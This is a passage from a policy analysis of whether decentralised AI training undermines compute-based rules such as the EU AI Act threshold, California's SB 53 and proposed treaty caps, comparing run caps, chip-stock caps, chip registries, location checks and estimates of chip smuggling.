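A fully decentralised run would have no such company. In a peer-to-peer network, the machines assign work and combine updates among themselves, and if one disappears, the others reorganise and continue. Kryś and colleagues warn that authorities might find no obvious point at which to intervene during training, or afterwards if the network also runs the finished model. They consider this a greater problem than publishing a model's weights. Anyone who wants to run a published model at scale still needs specialised chips, which are mostly in large clusters that authorities can reach.

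So far this is only a stated goal. Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training system in 2025, and the largest runs over the internet have had central parts, such as INTELLECT-2's trusted cluster and the Cloudflare storage behind Covenant-72B. A court order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the Covenant-72B run, at least until the organisers found another host. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised training stays far behind the frontier and defences against misuse improve. They also see benefits in spreading control over AI more widely.

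### Ball's case against compute thresholds

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training across several data centres undermines rules based on FLOP. His main example was a proposed duty for data centres to identify customers who use enough computing power to train a large model. He wrote that such a threshold would amount to instructions for avoiding the rule, because a customer could divide the run into three, four or many more parts and stay below the limit at each facility.

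The argument works well against rules that count FLOP by facility. It is weaker against the EU's and California's laws, which count the total FLOP used to train a model, however many facilities share the work. A developer could still hide part of that total, so enforcing these laws also depends on detection.

Ball noted that nobody knew whether a training run could use data centres with different owners or different types of chips. Covenant-72B has since been trained on hardware from many owners, and Google has trained one model on two generations of its chips, which largely resolves both doubts.

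He also had an older objection, unrelated to location. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, more efficient training lets developers build highly capable models below it. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would need only about 10^24 two years later. That tenfold reduction is much larger than anything a developer gains by dividing a run among a few sites. The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training took fewer FLOP than the threshold.

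The best reply to Ball is that there are few frontier developers, and most are known and open to audit. They announce their models because they need customers, so training in several cities doesn't make them anonymous. Ball was not very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would hide a run, and he accepted thresholds as a rough way to single out the models of the four largest companies for a couple of years. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, didn't have to search for data centres before sending its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 24 August 2026.

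Auditing takes people, but the EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Known developers may also keep some models private. The EU's act may apply even to models that a company never releases (Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Under the Commission's guidelines, it applies if the company's internal use of the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The act would not cover a secret model with no connection to Europe, or its developer.

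### What counts as one run?

Total training compute is still easy to calculate when sites join or leave partway through. Suppose four of the ten sites work for 60 days, then all ten work for another 40. At 10^23 FLOP per site per day, the first period adds 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the second adds 4 × 10^25, for a total of 6.4 × 10^25. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider likewise calculates each period separately and adds the results. It must also monitor the total during training, in case extra sites push the model over the threshold.

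Each participant may know only its own share. Validators in an open network also reject some contributions. The guidelines have no explicit rule for this wasted work, though they do require providers to count synthetic data they generated and then discarded.

Developers can also merge models, which means combining the weights of models they trained separately. If the ten sites never communicated during training and averaged their weights only at the end, the guidelines would still count all 10^26 FLOP. This matters because network monitoring might miss merging, which is the extreme case of low-communication training, with a single exchange. SB 53's definition refers to an original run and later modifications but doesn't mention merging, so a court might have to decide which of the ten models' FLOP to include.

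The EU's rule is looser for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model's provider doesn't have to count the FLOP used to train the larger model, but does have to count the FLOP used to generate the outputs if they are private.

The gap is bigger when different companies fine-tune a model in succession. When one company keeps improving its own model, the guidelines treat every stage as part of the same model, so the FLOP add up. But a different company that modifies the model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and four unrelated companies each add 2.9 × 10^24 in turn. The final model has used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold, yet by this test none of the four becomes a provider. If the original developer had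 ordered all the work, it would have to count the full total. The one-third test is only a guide, and the Commission could still designate the final model for its capabilities.

California's law has a similar problem. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP falls just below the 10^26 threshold. If a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total passes the threshold and the result seems to be a "frontier model". But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use for the model. Neither company used enough, so on a literal reading neither would be a frontier developer.

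With reinforcement learning, much of the computation may take place outside the cluster that updates the model. In the INTELLECT-2 run, volunteers' machines did 82 percent of it. Kryś and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can require 1,000 times as many runs of the model as updates to its weights, and that one Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning. The guidelines don't explicitly mention the model's attempts at practice problems, but a provider should presumably count them because they contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data.

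An auditor could estimate this part without visiting the volunteers. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training on it takes. The central cluster receives the attempts, and if it keeps a record of them, including those it discards, the auditor can calculate the FLOP from their length. An open project that published all its attempts might be able to argue for leaving this compute out, because the guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible data.

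The hardest case is a run with no single developer. Under the guidelines, when different people or organisations develop a model for a group, the provider is usually the group's coordinator but may be the group itself. The Commission would decide case by case. This approach would have worked for the internet runs so far, which all had organisers, but if a peer-to-peer network had no organiser, the Commission might have nobody to notify or fine. One of the internet runs, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is above the Commission's guideline of 10^23 for a general-purpose model, but only about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk.

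SB 53 fits pooled runs poorly because it applies to each developer separately. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of its requirements apply only if the developer passes both the FLOP and the revenue threshold. The law adds together the revenues of companies under common control, but not those of independent partners. Ten companies with revenues of $400 million each could therefore train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP together, and none would count as a large developer. A legislature could fix this by making every knowing participant responsible for the run's total compute.

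### A margin in the cap's favour

One advantage of a FLOP threshold is that it overstates what a run across scattered sites achieves. The compute penalty for ten sites is probably between 1.3 and 1.6, judging by the measurements with eight replicas and Epoch AI's rule. The run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore produce a model that a single cluster could train with 6 to 8 × 10^25. With 6,250 small sites, the estimated penalty is 5.5 to 12, so a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would match a single-cluster run of 0.8 to 1.8 × 10^24. A developer who obeys a run cap gains nothing by spreading out, and usually loses, whereas a limit on cluster size gives it a reason to spread out.

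The margin is small in the cases that matter most. With two sites, Charles and colleagues measured no penalty in their largest models. With ten, algorithms that improve threefold a year would cancel the margin in three to five months. A raw FLOP count is also strict mainly on groups that can't afford a large cluster. Consilience, for example, did poorly on tests but used nearly three times the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's guideline for general-purpose models. The guidelines do allow exceptions for models that lack general abilities.

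### States that pool their chips

A run cap is most useful when several owners combine chips that each may lawfully hold. Suppose a treaty allows each state 50,000 H100-equivalents, and four states use their full allowances to train one model for 100 days. Each contributes 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, for a total of 6.8 × 10^26. The penalty for splitting training across four sites is small, so the result would match a single-cluster run of more than 6 × 10^26. The run would comply with each state's allowance and with a limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents per physical cluster, but a run cap of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would forbid it. Each state could still train a smaller model alone.

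The treaty's drafters could instead add up the chips of allied states, but they would have to decide in advance which states to group, and two governments that are rivals when they sign might cooperate a few years later. The clause on joint work in Scher and colleagues' treaty would also cover the four sites, but inspectors would need the same proof as under a run cap.

That proof would be harder to get than it would be for one company with ten sites. Each government controls access to its own site and holds only part of the records, and all four have a reason to deny the project. Inspectors would need access in all four countries, or enough access in one to see its exchanges with the others. The rule would also have to hold each participant responsible for the whole run. Otherwise each government could truthfully declare its own 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP and claim to be well below the cap.

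## Do limits on chip holdings survive better?

Low-communication training lets a developer train one model on chips in ten cities, but it doesn't make the chips faster. A country with a fixed number of chips can perform only so many operations in a year, whether the chips are in one building or a thousand. A run spread over many sites also wastes some of its operations, so the developer needs more chips for the same result. A cap on chip holdings should therefore work at least as well as before, even though the new methods weaken limits on cluster size.

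In one of Rahman's simulations, a hidden network of 34 sites with 16 GH200 chips each (544 in total) takes two years to do work that a single cluster could do with 10^25 FLOP. The single cluster would need only about 200 of these chips to finish in the same time. Because distributed training requires more chips, Rahman considers a chip registry especially effective against it.

The argument is right about the most a country can compute, but distributed training also brings a single run closer to that maximum. Suppose a treaty allows each country one million H100s, and one country keeps them at 20 sites of 50,000. If a run has to stay within one site, it can use at most 50,000 chips. With DiLoCo, it can use all one million. The compute penalty is about 1.8 by Epoch AI's rule, so the distributed run is still worth 11 times as much as the largest single-site run. Drafters who had counted on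 each run staying at one site would need to lower the cap to 50,000 chips to rule out the larger run.

### How many chips a large run takes

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.25 × 10^22 in a year. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs 800 H100s for a year, and one at California's threshold of 10^26 needs 8,000. A run at 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, needs only 80.

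A developer needs fewer chips if it can wait longer. The run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 H100s to finish in 100 days, but only 4,000 to finish in two years. Training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, could halve all these figures. A cap on chips limits how fast an owner can compute, so it limits the size of a run only if something else limits how long the run can last.

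### How many chips exist

Epoch AI's December 2025 figure of 15.7 million H100-equivalents covers Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which also includes AMD and Huawei, gives a total of more than 15 million. Epoch AI's later *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a larger total of about 22 million, since it says 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Because that percentage is rounded, the implied total could be anywhere from 19 to 26 million.

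The stock has grown a lot since then. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If it keeps that pace through 2026, the world will have 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Recent sales make this extrapolation plausible. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

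These totals are estimates of chips sold and don't subtract chips that have broken down or gone out of use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. That is accurate enough to show that the stock is far larger than the number of chips a run needs. A one-year run of 10^26 FLOP needs 8,000 chips, which is less than one in 2,500 of a stock of 22 million.

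### What a national cap would stop

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI. At the end of 2025, the US share was roughly 16 million H100-equivalents and China's was roughly 2 million. The table shows what a country could do under various caps if it used all its chips for one training run, with each chip running at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed. It leaves out the compute penalty.

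| Cap per country, in H100-equivalents | Share of the US stock at the end of 2025 | Largest run in 100 days | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 32% | 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 1 million | 6% | 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 8,000 | 0.05% | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 800 | 0.005% | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

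A cap of one million chips per country would remove 94 percent of American capacity and half of China's, but either country could still complete a training run 34 times California's threshold in 100 days. The compute penalty of distributed training doesn't change this, because a country could keep its million chips at a few large sites.

A cap of 8,000 H100-equivalents would prevent anyone from completing a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP within a year. But it would leave the whole United States with less than a tenth of the computing capacity OpenAI alone had at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 103,000. Most commercial AI services would have to close. More efficient models would let the remaining chips serve more people, but better algorithms would also let a developer train a given model with fewer FLOP.

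Capping chips per company instead of per country doesn't solve the problem. Under a limit of 8,000 chips per company, the stock at the end of 2025 would have to be spread across at least 2,750 owners, and one developer could rent from many of them. To prevent this, the law would have to count rented chips as well as owned ones, which would require tracking customers.

A cap of millions of chips can still limit how much AI work a country does in total. According to Epoch AI, a laboratory with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. With fewer chips, it would have to choose between training, experiments and serving customers. A government that wants to slow AI development in general might value this, but that aim differs from keeping every model below a threshold.

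### Finding and counting the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips did the work their owner declared, that this work followed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A run cap requires all four tasks, while a stock cap requires only the last one and an accurate count of the declared chips.

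Baker and colleagues prefer to track chips instead of electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms and data, which take up very little space. Owners also give away less by declaring their chips than by declaring what they train. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

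Under a registry, owners would report when they acquire, transfer or scrap chips. Baker and colleagues say that listing every chip individually isn't strictly necessary but makes verification easier. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2025, so these five companies' records would cover most of it. The other 29 percent came to more than 6 million H100-equivalents, about 800 times as many as a one-year training run of 10^26 FLOP requires.

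A registry shows where each chip is supposed to be. To check a chip's location remotely, a trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. A slow network also delays the reply, so a late reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved.

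Location checks would help to find chips that have left their registered sites, but ten registered sites could still train one model without moving any chips, and an inspector can't tell from a chip's location what it is computing. Rahman therefore goes too far in writing that the checks would "preclude distributed training" if enough chips had them, on the grounds that authorities could track down the sites and would notice if many chips stopped replying.

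A chip could also need a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it, so a stolen or smuggled chip would eventually stop working. Rahman notes that current chips have neither licensing nor location checking, and that owners can add them later only if the chips already have suitable firmware (built-in control software).

**Purchase records.** Rahman estimates that hardware for a hidden network would cost $31 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for one of 10^26. Rahman expects purchases on the scale of $3.8 billion to be easy to detect when private companies make them in market economies. A $31 million purchase would stand out much less, since many companies spend that much on computing. Large purchases can also be diverted without being noticed for a while. In the largest smuggling case that Epoch AI describes, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server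 maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice 18 times a year from 2011, which Rahman cites as a precedent. Eighteen random visits would be unlikely to find small, scattered sites. If an evader used rooms in 100 of 100,000 suitable buildings, the visits would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding one. Inspectors therefore need leads from sales records, informants or intelligence services. A single site can provide evidence about the others, but asynchronous training can continue without it, so Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of all suspected sites.

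**Whistleblowers.** Many people would equip and maintain hidden sites, and Rahman suggests rewarding those who report unauthorised training runs. The proposal is modelled on the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. By May 2026 the US Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports in a similar way.

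The table gives Rahman's ratings of these measures and, for comparison, of monitoring internet traffic. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, since nobody has tested the measures against a real hidden run.

| Measure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
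| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about states. After interviewing 18 experts, they concluded that governments could build six largely independent ways of verifying an agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. These need relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

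Baker and colleagues' conclusions apply to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. This definition covers a run of 10^26 FLOP, but 800 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year without meeting it, and 80 could reach the treaty's ceiling. They chose this limit partly because checking smaller groups of chips would intrude on ordinary computer owners.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls on China provide the best evidence of how well governments track chips today. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about a third of the country's AI computing capacity.

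Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that allegedly went missing or were diverted. Some of the allegations may be false, and most smuggling is probably never discovered, so Epoch AI adjusted for both and got about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales and got about 700,000. Epoch AI gave the first method more weight, but the combined estimate is close to the second because of how it averaged the two ranges. The two methods agree fairly well, although each depends on guesses about what investigators missed.

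The smuggled chips could complete more than 80 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, or 36 at the low end of the range. Even with them, China had only about an eighth of the American total. A leak of this size may be tolerable if the policy aims to keep one country well behind another, but not if it aims to keep anyone from having 8,000 unrecorded chips.

A registry might have caught some of these chips earlier. In one case, reporters found that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had listed the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove that the chips went to China, but authorities with a registry could make such comparisons routinely instead of relying on journalists.

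### Old chips

A registry that starts with new chips leaves out all those already sold. This mattered less when developers wanted thousands of identical chips in one cluster, because a mix of older chips from different owners was of little use for a large training run. Asynchronous training can combine chips of different generations, so, as Rahman warns, an evader could add untracked older chips to a registered group of new ones.

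Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a little under a third of the H100's 16-bit speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 2,500 A100s running for a year, before adding any compute penalty. The chips alone would cost $18 million at Rahman's assumed price of $7,000 each. Google has tested only mixtures of chips with similar speeds, but an evader could compensate for a larger difference in speed by putting more of the slower chips at a site. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s and have three times as much memory, so each site could also hold a larger model.

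The problem shrinks only slowly. If world capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before 2026 will make up less than 6 percent of it by the end of 2028. But the number of old chips is what matters to an evader, and that won't fall until the chips wear out or their owners scrap them. Epoch AI says AI chips generally last several years, though experts disagree about how many.

MIRI wants governments to locate and start tracking a very large percentage of existing chips on the day the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues takes effect. Governments would have to find more than 99.96 percent of a stock of 22 million chips to leave too few for a one-year training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the evader had to use thousands of sites, with a 12-fold compute penalty, finding 99.6 percent would be enough. Both figures assume the worst case, in which one group holds every missing chip. In practice,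 the missing chips would have many owners, and no single group could collect them all. An incomplete registry can therefore still prevent a large secret run if the authorities notice someone buying up unregistered chips.

### Stock caps and run caps compared

Distributed training makes both kinds of limit harder to enforce, but it hides training runs more than it hides chips. A large run no longer needs a conspicuous site, but chips are still made in factories and recorded when sold, wherever they end up. Satellite searches, which already miss many small sites, become less useful for finding either runs or chips.

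A cap on training runs is still far more precise than a cap on chip holdings, because it leaves other uses of the chips alone. Distributed training makes the holdings cap's imprecision a bigger problem. An owner can now put almost all of its chips into one run, so drafters have to assume that it might and set the cap lower to get the same assurance. Much of the burden would fall on companies that never train large models. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing capacity isn't used by the leading laboratories.

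Distributed training also increases the burden of a run cap, though from a lower starting level than a stock cap's. Inspectors who once watched a few giant data centres may have to examine many ordinary ones and ask hosting companies which customers used which chips. Most of those customers would have no part in large training runs. A stock cap covers all these sites from the start, so distributed training adds no such burden.

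If each country or company has its own chip allowance, several owners can stay within their allowances and still train one very large model together, so pooling favours the run cap. A limit on the world's total stock of chips doesn't have this weakness, because nobody is outside it to pool with. The nearest existing proposal is the power to restrict chip production in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. A global limit would have to be extremely low to prevent a single large run, so it too works better for slowing overall growth.

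### Chip records as evidence for a run cap

Governments can use both limits, and the strongest case for tracking chips may be that it makes a cap on training runs enforceable. Inspectors can first use a registry to identify the owners they can ignore. For example, an owner with 300 H100s can't complete a run of 10^25 FLOP within a year alone, even with 8-bit numbers.

For larger owners, inspectors can compare what the chips could have done with what the owner says they did, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. A site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If its owner can show that 70 percent of the chips' time went to serving customers but has no records for the rest, the unrecorded 30 percent is enough for 10^25 FLOP of training. At one site this might be idle time, but ten sites with the same gap could together have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP.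 Inspectors can add up the gaps only if they know which sites exist, how many chips each has and who controls them.

Accounting for chip use has to be very accurate at the biggest sites. A comparison in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* between SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors could account for its use only to within 5 percent, the uncertainty would cover 58,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 7 × 10^26 operations in a year. The owner of such a site could hide a large run inside it without a compute penalty or secret rooms in other cities. A complete registry would not reveal this, so a run cap also depends on good checks of how registered chips are used.

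Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of exposing a false declaration about a known site but only a 30 percent chance of finding hidden chips, a violator would hide chips. Better audits of known data centres would then barely raise the chance of catching the violator until governments improved their chip records. If records were good but audits were poor, the violator would use registered chips instead.

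If these checks failed, a loose stock cap could still limit how much computation a violator performed before others noticed. A country with one million H100-equivalents that secretly broke a run cap could perform at most 3.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 16 bits, while one with 16 million could perform up to 5.5 × 10^28.
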